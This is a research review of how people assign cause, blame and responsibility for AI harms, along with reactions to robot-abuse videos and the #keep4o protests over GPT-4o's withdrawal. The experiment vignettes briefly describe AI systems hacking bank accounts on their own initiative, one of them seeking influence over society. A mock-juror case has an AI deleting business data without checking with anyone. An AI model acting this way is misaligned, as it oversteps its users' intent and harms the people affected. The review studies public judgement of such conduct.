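Cause and blame are hard to tell apart in most comments, so experimenters ask about them separately. Carro and Lagnado ran five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US, all using a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how much each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame.

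The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, the user orders the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, which is misuse. In another, the user asks the AI only to make money, and the AI chooses to hack. In the third, the AI decides on its own to seek influence over society, concludes that it needs money, and hacks the accounts. The last two are misalignment, in which an AI acts in ways its user didn't intend.

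| Who chose what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Ratings of cause and blame differed most clearly for the obedient AI, which scored 62 for causing the losses but only 47 for blame. When the AI chose the hacking itself, it scored higher than the user on both measures. Whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. An AI that pursued power on its own initiative received no more blame than one that chose a criminal way to carry out an innocent request.

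In the last version, the user's average blame rating was 49, which is surprising because the user hadn't asked for anything harmful, or even for money. Some participants may have thought the user should have supervised the AI. But an average near the middle of the scale could also reflect disagreement among participants. In the first experiment, which used the version with the innocent request, the user's average blame was 45 with a standard deviation of 35, so individual ratings varied widely.

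In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. A human who chose to hack when asked only to make money scored about 94 for blame. An AI that made the same choice scored 74, which is lower but still high.

Ratings also changed when the fourth experiment added a developer, who had either ignored safety tests showing that the AI could attack banks or never run the tests. Participants gave the developer a large causal role in both cases. Their ratings of the AI stayed much the same, but their ratings of the user fell, particularly when the user had only asked for money. Each party was rated on a separate scale, so a high rating for the developer did not require a lower one for the user.

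The description of the AI also affected how much people blamed the user. When the fifth experiment presented the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame in the innocent-request version fell from 50 to 28, even though the user's actions were the same. This could complicate comparisons between comments on different news stories, because a more detailed description of the technology might shift blame away from the user.

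All five experiments were about bank hacking, and people may judge a false medical answer or a biased hiring decision differently.

### Who is at fault, and who pays?

An AI has no money and can't be sued, so if people blame it for harm, someone else has to bear the cost. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested who that would be by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases of accidental harm: a scam with a cloned voice, a diet plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and deleted business data.

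The mock jurors first learned three legal tests for fault: whether someone had failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without them, and whether they could have foreseen it. They then divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Participants who had understood the case well enough made 389 judgements, and they assigned the AI some of the fault in 97 (25%) of them. They did so in 40% of judgements about the leaked manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in only 16% of those about the scam and 10% of those about the diet plan, in which the deployer did not help cause the harm.

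Some jurors treated the AI as partly independent of the company that deployed it. One gave the AI 65 points of blame for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and none to the company, which hadn't been directly involved. Others thought the AI was at fault but could do only what its deployer allowed.

These jurors weren't noticeably more inclined to see minds in machines. The fault they gave the AI correlated only weakly with how much agency (0.12) and experience (0.11) they credited to the AI systems they used in daily life, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), the most important factor in whether people blamed an AI was whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Some participants rejected the idea outright, because "blame cannot be assigned to software".

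Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 points again among the other three. Three jurors had started with exactly the same division in the manuscript case: 10 points for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. They did quite different things with the AI's 15 points:

- One gave all 15 to the deployer, ending with 10 for the victim, 55 for the deployer and 35 for the user.
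- One scaled everybody up, to 12, 47 and 41.
- One ended with 25, 30 and 45. The deployer now had less fault than before, and the victim had two and a half times as much.

The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's fault goes to the victim or the user, and they measured it in two ways. The first assumes that the deployer should take over all the AI's fault, so the second and third jurors both show leakage. The other assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion:

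expected share = 100 × original share ÷ (100 − the AI's share)

The expected figure for the victim here is 100 × 10 ÷ 85, or about 11.8. The second juror's answer matches this after rounding and shows no leakage, but the third juror gave the victim 13 points more than expected.

By the first measure, blame shifted in 71 of the 97 judgements (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. The second measure excludes two judgements that had given the AI all the fault. By that measure, blame shifted in 26 of the remaining 95 (27%).

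The 73% figure depends on the view that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, and jurors who thought the AI had acted independently had no particular reason to agree. The stricter 27% figure is better evidence that blame moved towards victims and users, but it may be too high. It would still count a juror who split the AI's 15 points equally, five to each party, as shifting blame to the victim. Some jurors may also have changed their minds on second reading, and no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still included.

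Either way, researchers who label comments using a single category for "the AI is to blame" and "the company is to blame" would be assuming that the two mean the same thing, an assumption many of these jurors didn't share.

In the last stage, the jurors learned how fault turns into money and saw a live calculation of who would pay what. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim with 50% or more of the fault receives nothing. Few jurors moved the victim just below the threshold, as many would have done if they were choosing the level of fault to get the payment they wanted. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed a threshold after the jurors had learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't. In a pooled analysis, judgements shifted slightly in the victim's favour, by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). So most jurors judged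 fault separately from payment, at least when the researchers asked them to.

Few participants crossed a threshold, and none of those who gave a reason acknowledged the rule or its effect on the victim's compensation. One reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be compensated, and gave almost the same explanation as before. The reasons people write down, in a study or in a comment, may therefore not be their actual reasons.

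### Who should prevent the next harm?

People often assign the job of preventing AI harms to someone they don't blame for them. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the US using 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each scenario illustrated one of 12 ways generative AI can fail. In one, a user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and Waso suggests one that contains nuts.

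Participants also said who should address the potential harms of generative AI. They named regulators and government bodies in 48.9% of cases and AI companies in 46.7%. Only 11.6% mentioned users and 7.1% the general public. The categories overlap, and 29.5% of participants wanted several parties to share the work. They often thought companies were best placed to act, because "they built it", but that governments would have to make sure the companies did.

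What people ask others to prevent depends partly on which failures they notice. When given only a situation and asked what might go wrong, participants often mentioned false statements (26.7% of responses) or otherwise poor answers (27.8%). They rarely mentioned malicious use or the way companies collect training data. People who didn't use generative AI brought up data collection more often, and one said the technology was built on the theft of intellectual property.

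Participants were unusually familiar with the technology. About 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey that Li and colleagues cite. The title of the recruitment notice also mentioned generative AI. The near tie between government and companies may not hold in other samples. Li and colleagues describe another survey of US adults, by David and colleagues, in which people gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations.

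### What posts say about regulation

Many posts about regulation don't demand anything. In the Weibo corpus of Lai and colleagues, most of the roughly 18,000 posts on governance and regulation were neutral or informational. The topic includes posts that report a new rule as well as posts that call for one, so its size is weak evidence of how many people want regulation, or of what kind they want.

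*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) recorded what people recommended before ChatGPT was released. It analysed 395 articles from public accounts on the messaging app WeChat and 372 posts from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, found by searching for "AI ethics" and "AI morality". The earliest were from 2014, and the search ran to the end of 2020. The general public wrote 65.3% of the Zhihu posts but only 6.3% of the WeChat articles, almost half of which were by researchers.

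On WeChat, 31.2% of recommendations were for laws, regulations or standards, and only 4.8% were for people to take responsibility for adapting to AI themselves. On Zhihu, personal responsibility was the most common recommendation (28.3%), ahead of technical fixes (17%) and laws or standards (15.1%). One Zhihu user advised people to keep learning and pick up a little programming. Letting companies regulate themselves made up 9.9% of recommendations on WeChat, mostly from technology companies, and 5.7% on Zhihu.

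The experts were also more concerned about responsibility. It was the most common concern on WeChat (18.1%), where writers discussed whether an AI can be a moral agent and who is liable when it fails. On Zhihu it made up only 4.1%, and the discussion was mostly about liability for self-driving cars.

The Zhihu percentages rest on very few posts. Only 14.2% of the 372 posts (about 53) recommended anything, and the lead for personal responsibility comes from about 15 of those. The two researchers also seem to have coded one platform each, after comparing their labels on 20 items from each platform, so some of the difference between the platforms may come from the coders. Both platforms are also censored, which may make some demands on the government riskier to post than advice to learn programming.

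Online criticism in China can precede official action. In 2018, Weibo users attacked the AI company Megvii over a demonstration video of a system that monitors pupils' faces and emotions in school. Mao and Shi-Kupfer report that after the backlash, the Ministry of Education issued guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in education.

### Bans, liability, disclosure and company restraint

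People who say "something must be done about AI" may want very different remedies. A ban forbids a product or a use whether or not it has harmed anyone yet, while liability leaves the product on the market but makes someone pay when it causes harm. Nguyen and colleagues propose a form of liability in which a victim could recover full compensation from any deployer or user of generative AI whose carelessness was partly to blame, so that the victim wouldn't lose out if another party at fault had no money.

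Disclosure rules require companies to tell people something, such as that an image is artificial. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wanted everyone who uses AI to receive "a disclosure about the harms that AI could cause". This might help someone who wants to use AI carefully, but it would not help a person who appears in someone else's deepfake.

Company restraint means a firm changes, limits or withholds its own product. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* gives examples from OpenAI, which announced that ChatGPT would help users reflect on personal challenges instead of answering directly, and would remind them to take breaks. After the 16-year-old's death, the company said it was working on stronger protections for teenagers and easier access to emergency services. His parents' lawsuit is a demand for liability, and someone could support it without being satisfied by the product changes,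 or the reverse.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer's category for laws and standards could include the first three remedies. It would group a writer who wants to outlaw facial recognition in schools with one who wants a technical standard for it, although they disagree about whether schools should use it.

Blaming an AI company doesn't imply wanting a new law, so it would be a mistake to count everyone who is angry with one as a supporter of regulation. Some people may think that victims can sue under existing law, or that customers should leave. Others may expect politicians to write a bad law, or one that large firms would find easier to comply with than small ones. Many demands are for things that only the company can do, such as those users made of OpenAI when it withdrew GPT-4o.

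*I don't Want You to Die* (2025) examines what people thought after Moxie, a robot companion for children that some had treated as a friend, was discontinued. Participants divided responsibility for a child's suffering among several parties, and their answers varied with their politics and whether they had children. They were also polarised over whether anyone should have to keep such a robot running. Some suggested practical ways to do it, while others opposed the requirement.

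People can also want a law without blaming anyone. Some of Li and colleagues' participants called for a universal basic income or public job training to make up for jobs lost to AI. A person can accept that an employer broke no rules and deceived nobody by replacing staff with software, and still want the government to support those who lost their jobs.

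## How do viewers react to videos of robots being mistreated?

In February 2015 Boston Dynamics, then part of Google, released a YouTube video of Spot, a 160-pound four-legged robot. Employees kicked it to show how well it kept its balance, and many viewers objected. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) quotes a Reddit user who knew that Spot was "not sentient" but would still feel "a twinge of guilt after kicking it". *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) quotes a Twitter user who felt sorry for the robot because it looked so dog-like, and added, "Poor Spot!" The animal rights group PETA said it wouldn't lose sleep over the incident, but that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate".

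Other people joked about revenge. The Next Web's *Boston Dynamics shows off new robot dog* (2015) said that robots will one day be able to search YouTube and may take revenge on the employee who kicked the dog. Quartz's *Google creates an ominous robotic dog, and repeatedly kicks it* described the robot, Spot, as storing memories of its mistreatment.

In August 2015, vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot the size of a five-year-old, with pool noodles for arms and legs. It couldn't move by itself and relied on strangers for lifts. It had crossed Canada safely but lasted only two weeks in the United States. The World (2015) reported that people apologised to it on behalf of their species and that many called for revenge. One fan wanted to bring "hitchBOT's murderers to justice", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fans demand justice for hitchBOT, 'killed' after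 only two weeks in US*, but the robot's creators did not want to press charges.

Fraser, Zeller and colleagues, two of whom had created the robot hitchBOT, compared 18,345 tweets from before its destruction with 45,287 from afterwards (*How do we feel when a robot dies?*, 2019). Using a list of words that people associate with particular emotions, they found that the share of words associated with anger was 4.7 times as high afterwards, disgust 3.8 times and sadness 3.6 times.

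Some of this increase probably came from the news itself, since describing the attack required words like "destroyed" (3,061 uses) or "demise" (1,477). "Murder" appeared 413 times, in fewer than 1% of the later tweets. The word list also couldn't detect irony. Words associated with trust became slightly more common after the attack, partly because people sarcastically welcomed hitchBOT to "the city of brotherly love".

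A minority were pleased that hitchBOT was destroyed. One tweet congratulated Philadelphia and called the robot "a smug bastard" who "deserved to die". The writer gave hitchBOT a gender and a personality but no sympathy, while others mourned it only as equipment in a science experiment. People can therefore talk about a robot as if it were a person without taking its side.

### Six classifiers and 103,413 YouTube comments

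Tolj, Neef and Bruno's *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) is the largest study of these reactions. In May 2025 they chose 13 YouTube videos in which real people abuse real robots, mostly physically or verbally. They dropped the comments on one video of a two-legged robot because it had only 169. That left 103,413 comments: 58,826 about humanoid robots, 27,193 about delivery robots and 17,394 about animal-like robots.

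Besides the type of robot, the videos differ in who mistreats it, how and where. In one, a Boston Dynamics employee pushes the humanoid robot Atlas with a hockey stick during a demonstration. In another, internet celebrities kick and mock a humanoid in a private home. All six delivery-robot videos come from a single channel, Film The Robots LA, whose owner follows the robots along the pavement and insults them. Tolj and colleagues excluded videos with suggestive background music, such as a song about getting knocked down, which probably removed some of the more openly comic ones.

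Three of the videos, one for each type of robot, received 77% of the comments, so comparing robot types is close to comparing three videos. The Atlas demonstration had 47,104 comments, or 80% of those about humanoids, and one Boston Dynamics video had 92% of those about animal-like robots.

Two people labelled 900 of the most-liked comments as positive, neutral or negative, and agreed on 75.78% of them, a figure not corrected for chance. Agreement was highest for humanoids (81.67%) and lowest for delivery robots (68.00%). The comments they disagreed about often contained sarcasm, emojis, references to popular culture, or phrases such as "I'm dying", which can express laughter or distress.

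Tolj and colleagues then tested six classifiers on the 682 comments that both people had labelled the same way. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

| Classifier | Type | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | Word list with rules | 62.5% | 0.59 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa | Language model trained on tweets | 69.6% | 0.62 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa (later version) | The same, with more tweets | 71.6% | 0.62 |
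| Mistral 7B | General-purpose language model | 82.1% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose language model | 83.9% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | General-purpose language model | 84.6% | 0.80 |

The general-purpose models did best, but their prompts included the researchers' labelling rules and some example comments, whereas the other three tools relied on their usual definitions of positive and negative. The test also left out the 218 comments on which the two people had disagreed, which were probably the hardest. But all three general-purpose models are small, so 0.80 is not the upper limit for language models.

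All six classifiers gave the same label to only 27,427 comments (26.5%) in the full corpus. VADER split the comments roughly equally between the three labels, the Twitter models mostly chose neutral or negative, and the general-purpose models mostly chose negative. Part of the disagreement came from references to science fiction. The general-purpose models tended to label references to the dystopian series Black Mirror as negative, as instructed, while the older tools labelled them as neutral.

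The type of robot made almost no difference to the labels. Tolj and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). For a table of three labels and three robot types, the formula is:

V = √(χ² ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of comments, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if sentiment were unrelated to robot type. For the 27,427 comments on which all six agreed, χ² was 57.46, so V was √(57.46 ÷ 54,854), or about 0.03. V was 0.06 for the comments where the three general-purpose models agreed and 0.09 for those where the three older tools agreed. All three associations were statistically significant, but with this many comments even a trivial difference will be significant.

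A small V means that the mix of labels was similar, but the reactions themselves could still differ. If viewers pitied the humanoids and feared the robot dogs, both reactions would count as negative and V would still be close to zero.

Earlier comment studies did find that appearance matters, but they mostly examined whether robots seemed creepy. *It is really interesting how that small robot impacts humans* (Łupkowski, Danilewicz and colleagues, 2022) reviews several of them. The largest, by Ratajczyk, covered 224,544 comments on 1,515 YouTube videos and found that people used more words related to eeriness for very humanlike robots. These results don't conflict with those of Tolj and colleagues, because their videos contained no very humanlike robots.

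### Do most comments express concern for the robot?

Tolj and colleagues write that most of the comments they analysed express concern for the robots' well-being. Their labels can't show this, because they count a comment as negative if it expresses pity, sadness, discomfort, moral condemnation or anger at the mistreatment, or if it predicts that robots will remember the abuse and take revenge. "Poor thing", "what a horrible man" and "we'll all pay for this when they take over" would all be labelled negative, but only the first is clearly about the robot's well-being.

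Researchers can choose whether to classify sympathy for robots as a negative reaction. Tolj and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues of 2,067 comments on TikTok videos of delivery robots. The comments were largely positive, and many expressed affection for the robots or sympathy for ones that seemed stuck.

The counts of sympathetic phrases are far too small to show that most commenters sympathized with the robots. "Poor robot" appeared 560 times in negative comments among the 57,766 on which the three older tools agreed, or about once per hundred comments. Among the 27,427 comments on which all six classifiers agreed, the leading phrases were "feel bad robot" (369 times), "stop bullying" (241) and "poor Austin" (224), which refers to one of the delivery robots. Even if each of these came from a different comment, only 3% of those comments would contain one.

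These counts don't disprove the claim either, since people can express sympathy in other ways, such as "leave him alone" or a crying emoji. To find out how common concern is, someone would have to label a random sample of the negative comments for pity, condemnation, fear and jokes separately.

The 27,427 comments that all six classifiers labeled the same way are the best evidence for the claim. Most were negative, and sympathetic phrases dominated the negative ones, which contained no science-fiction references. But requiring agreement favors comments that openly express pity, so this quarter of the corpus isn't typical of the rest. VADER, one of the classifiers, looks for emotional words, so all six could easily label "I feel bad for the robot" negative, but they probably wouldn't all do so for "they will remember this."

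Commenters repeatedly and explicitly expressed pity for all three types of robot, including delivery carts whose only human features are LED eyes and a name. Few commenters seem to have enjoyed the abuse, since the general-purpose models labelled only 10% to 17% of all comments positive, the category for enjoyment, praise and amusement.

### What happens when researchers ask every viewer?

Experimenters can also question viewers who would never have posted a comment.

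Küster and colleagues showed each of 160 people one of five videos. Four showed the robot dog Spot or the humanoid Atlas, either harmed or unharmed, and the fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The researchers expected viewers to see more of a mind in a robot that was harmed. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013) describes earlier research that found this effect even for corpses. One explanation is that people who see someone do harm assume there must be a victim who can feel it.

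Viewers who saw robots being harmed did not rate them higher for pain, experience, agency or consciousness than viewers who saw unharmed robots. They rated Spot as less conscious when a person was harming it. This may be because the unharmed Spot opened a door, which impressed people. The harmed and unharmed videos therefore differed in what the robots could do as well as in how people treated them.

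Participants thought the harmed Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than either the unharmed Atlas or the harmed Spot, although they didn't consider it more conscious. Küster and colleagues see this as support for relational ethics, the view that an entity's moral status depends on how it relates to us rather than on properties such as consciousness. But the result concerns how people grant moral status, not whether they are right to, and it comes from groups of about 30 people.

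The participants were also much less outraged than the 2015 comments suggest. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), they rated the treatment of Atlas 3.13 on average and the treatment of Spot 3.91, just below the midpoint of 4. These averages could hide strong disagreement, but they aren't evidence that the public broadly condemns kicking a robot dog.

People who watched either Boston Dynamics robot, whether or not it was harmed in the video, were more worried about AI displacing jobs than people who watched the Roomba. They were also more hopeful about AI in transport and entertainment. So someone who writes about a robot takeover under the Atlas video may be reacting to the robot's abilities rather than to its mistreatment with a hockey stick.

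The experiment in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* compared a spider-like robot, a two-legged one and a humanoid. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) appear to describe the same 201 participants in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, since the average age, the numbers of men and women, and the average anger score are identical in both papers. The two papers should therefore count as one experiment.

Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (an average of 4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). They also reported more guilt about the two-legged robot than about the spider, but the difference in guilt between the humanoid and the spider was not statistically significant. Software that tracked participants' faces by webcam detected the most anger in those who watched the two-legged robot. Participants averaged only 0.16 brief angry expressions each, so at least 84% of them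 showed none.

The researchers also tested whether people's moral values affected their reactions. They scored how much more each participant cared about harm and fairness than about loyalty, authority and purity, and called this difference "progressivism". The type of robot affected how angry participants felt, but progressivism had no significant effect on anger. High scorers differed only in being more willing to be physically close to the robots.

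The paper's claim that moral values shape how people reason about robot abuse therefore rests on participants' written answers. Low scorers who saw the two more humanlike robots often criticised the abuser's character, and about 40% of them supported some legal protection for robots. High scorers wrote more about the future, for example saying that there should be laws if robots become sentient. But many high scorers also criticised the abuser's character, and the paper gives few counts, so the difference between the groups may be small.

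It isn't clear why robot type affected anger in this experiment but barely affected sentiment on YouTube. Anger is a narrower measure than negative sentiment, and the spider may have seemed more like a mere machine than anything in the YouTube videos. The abuse also differed, since the people who kicked the humanlike robots laughed at them, whereas some viewers thought the removal of the spider's legs was a test. Indifferent viewers, like the participant whose whole reaction to the spider video was "Nothing, its a robot", may also be less likely to comment on YouTube. If so, the comments under different videos will look more alike than the viewers' reactions are.

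### What does "poor robot" mean?

A commenter who writes "poor robot" may believe that the robot is suffering, may disapprove of the person mistreating it, or may be pretending for fun. Only the first involves attributing feelings to the robot, and it has the least direct evidence.

People can attribute a mind to a robot without thinking the robot matters morally. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, studied 6,438 posts in online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They found that 60% of participants talked about AIBO as having mental states, but few (12%, according to Fraser and colleagues) attributed moral standing to it, such as deserving respect or having rights. Yet when someone threw an AIBO into the garbage on live television, some forum users were outraged.

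Viewers can also pity a robot without believing that it suffers. The Conversation's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* compares this to fiction, where we may pity a film character without believing that the character feels anything. Several participants in the experiment with the spider-like robot described this reaction. One wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." Another found the treatment morally acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain".

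Some participants wanted robots to have the same protection from mistreatment as animals. Yang and colleagues report that viewers of the humanoid robot drew particularly strong comparisons with animals, but elsewhere their paper describes the same robot as four-legged and animal-like, so its appearance may not explain those comparisons. A later section covers surveys of how many people think a machine could suffer.

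Disapproval of the abuser is much easier to find in the participants' answers. One participant asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Another said that whoever mistreats a robot would probably mistreat people. Neither objection requires believing that the robot is conscious. Others objected to the waste of expensive property.

Robert Sparrow thinks that cruelty to a robot can reveal a vice but that kindness to one doesn't deserve praise. Mark Coeckelbergh objects that the two should be treated alike, partly because vice, like virtue, takes practical wisdom. To harm a robot on purpose, for example, you have to know its weak points. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) is the first experiment to test Sparrow's proposal. If people judge as he proposes, angry comments under a video of abuse are weak evidence that the same viewers would admire someone who helped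 a robot up.

Commenters commonly play along with a robot's persona, and it is often hard to tell whether they are sincere. A person wrote hitchBOT's tweets in the robot's voice, including the line "Sometimes bad things happen to good robots", and all the tweets that Fraser and colleagues collected mentioned its account. Someone who apologised to hitchBOT was talking to a character, much as a child might apologise to a teddy bear. Fraser and colleagues don't think these people literally believed the robot was alive, noting that we also call a battery "dead", but they do think the choice of words reflected a real emotional connection.

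On YouTube, the most frequent phrase in the comments that the older tools labelled positive was a Simpsons joke about welcoming our new overlords, which appeared 80 times. "Robot lives matter" appeared 124 times in comments that all three general-purpose models labelled negative. This phrase could be a sincere plea, a parody of Black Lives Matter, or a joke by someone who also felt sorry for the robot.

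The rest of a comment sometimes shows what the writer means by "poor robot". "Poor robot, that must have hurt" attributes pain to the robot, "poor robot, what kind of person does that?" condemns the abuser, and "poor robot, please remember I was on your side" is a joke about a robot uprising. When the whole comment is "poor robot", a coder can record that it expresses pity but would have to guess why.

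## What did users say when GPT-4o was withdrawn?

The people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had used it themselves, and some had talked to it for months as a friend or partner. By contrast, most people who pity a kicked robot on YouTube have never encountered it in person.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it and most users lost access to the older model. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o on X, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) follows the dispute over the following months. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that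 it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13.

### Nine days in August 2025

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the reaction to the first removal. (This is not the Weibo study by Lai, Ran and colleagues.) Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 381 accounts, dated August 6 to 14, 2025. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Two people checked every post for ten codes, and their agreement was high on a measure designed for rare labels. A post could receive several codes, and Lai counted a code only when both people had chosen it.

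Users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion in about 27% of the posts (402), practical dependence on it in 13% (192), and both in 6%. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Most posts (59%) received none of the ten codes.

The 13% figure probably overstates practical dependence, because most of the 192 posts behind it seem to be about feeling understood rather than getting work done. Only 55 posts (3.7%) were coded for productivity, while 143 were coded for "personal relevance", which covers feeling valued, confident and understood. One post was coded for relying on the model for decisions. These counts add up to 199, which is consistent with 192 posts if a few received two codes.

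The 27% figure for attachment may be too low. Lai counted 402 posts as expressing attachment, but the most common code, "reverse tool perception", applied to 489 posts, or 33% of the corpus. That code covers people who saw the model as more than a tool and expected it to understand their feelings, and the attachment count must leave out some of their posts.

Lai also suspected that the loss of choice had turned private grief into collective protest. A program searched the posts for words about losing a choice and for the language of rights, such as "consent" and "democracy". The language of rights appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a lost choice and 14.9% of those that didn't. Posts that mentioned a lost choice weren't significantly more likely to contain the language of grief and friendship. Lai thinks this fits reactance, the tendency to resist when someone openly takes away a freedom.

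| How the post described losing a choice | Posts | Share with the language of rights |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only implicitly ("suddenly changed") | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicitly ("can't choose") | 41 | 14.6% |
| As coercion ("forced") | 31 | 51.6% |

The whole difference depends on the 31 posts in the last row. Lai's percentages imply that the program found a lost choice in about 83 posts, and that 23 of them (27.7%) used the language of rights. Sixteen of those 23 were among the 31 posts about coercion. Without these 31, 7 of the remaining 52 posts (13%) used the language of rights, slightly less than in posts that didn't mention a lost choice. Lai treats the steep rise as suggestive because there are so few posts, but the same caution should apply to the 27.7%.

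Lai's choice of words for the two lists may also have created part of the rise. Lai kept the lists separate, but the examples for coercion include "removed without consent" and the examples for rights include "consent". A single complaint containing the first phrase could have counted toward both measures.

The program also missed most of the posts that mentioned a lost choice. Its precision was 84%, but its recall was only about 10%, which implies that the human coders found a lost choice in roughly 665 posts. Nearly 600 of those were put in the comparison group, which was supposed to contain only posts that didn't mention one. Lai had human labels for both lost choice and rights, and comparing those would have been a better test. It is plausible that losing a choice made people angry. Many of the quoted posts support this, including one that said, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to,"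 but the statistics add little to that evidence.

### Eight months and 38 languages

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February. Wu wrote a codebook and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to label the posts with it. The model classified 57,419 of them as clear enough to analyse.

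Wu separated each post's topic, its reason for keeping GPT-4o, and its demands. Of the clear posts, 22,879 included a reason, and the model could assign up to two to each post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason | Share of all clear posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and relationship | 36.7% | 14.6% |
| Style and quality of conversation | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | 11.7% |
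| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% | 10.0% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% | 4.5% |

In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to take responsibility in some way, for example by explaining its decisions or answering users' concerns. In 42%, they asked for access to GPT-4o, and in about 1%, they wanted a refund or some other specific compensation.

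Wu's tests of the labels are unfinished. So far they cover only the labels for reasons, using a sample of 200 posts that five language models and one person labelled independently. The person's agreement with the majority of the models, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.52 for personalised help to 0.80 for the lack of an alternative. It was 0.62 for trust and relationship and 0.59 for users' rights.

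Wu also compared the full set of reasons each coder gave a post, dividing the number of reasons two coders shared by the number that either had used. If one coder chose trust and rights and the other chose only trust, the score would be one half. The average score between the person and the majority of the models was 0.72.

These figures suggest that the main reasons are recognisable, but one person's labels are a weak check on a corpus of this size. The check also compared that person's labels with the majority label from five models, not with those of GPT-4o mini alone, which labelled the full corpus. Wu hasn't yet tested the labels for subjects or demands in the same way.

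The codebook had no fitting subject for 13,085 of the clear posts (22.8%). That is more than the 15.3% in the largest subject, OpenAI's response and users' trust in the company. Wu sensibly left these posts unassigned rather than force them into a category, but assigning them could change the ranking of subjects. Wu also searched again for missed posts in the categories where misses seemed likely. This probably made those categories more complete, but also larger relative to categories that had no second search.

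### Why do the two studies differ?

Attachment was about half as common in Wu's study (14.6% of all clear posts) as in Lai's (27% of all posts). Wu's higher figure of 36.7% is a share of only the posts that gave a reason, so it can't be compared directly with Lai's. The gap for rights is smaller. About 16% of posts in Lai's corpus used the language of rights, and 11.7% in Wu's gave users' rights as a reason.

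The studies' definitions probably explain much of the difference in attachment. Under Wu's rules, "I miss 4o" doesn't count as a reason, because the writer hasn't explained why missing the model is a reason to keep it. Lai's coders looked for signs of a bond and didn't require an argument, so they could count the same comment as attachment.

Unlike Wu, Lai also included replies, which made up 40% of the posts. Almost half of these replies went to OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman. People may write more personally when they address someone directly, as in "This feels cruel, Sam."

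The period also matters, because Lai's nine-day study period covers the shock of the removal and OpenAI's quick reversal. By February 2026 users had also been arguing for months about model switching and safety restrictions, and 5,746 of Wu's posts demanded an end to such interventions. Some users who were merely upset in August may have given up by then, leaving a more organised campaign with more developed arguments. Wu's corpus also includes people writing in other languages, who may have had different complaints.

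Because all these things changed at once, the two sets of percentages can't show whether users became less attached to GPT-4o or more interested in their rights. A simple check would be to apply both codebooks to the same posts. Lai's corpus has 884 posts that aren't replies, and most of them should also be in Wu's.

### Rights for users or for the model?

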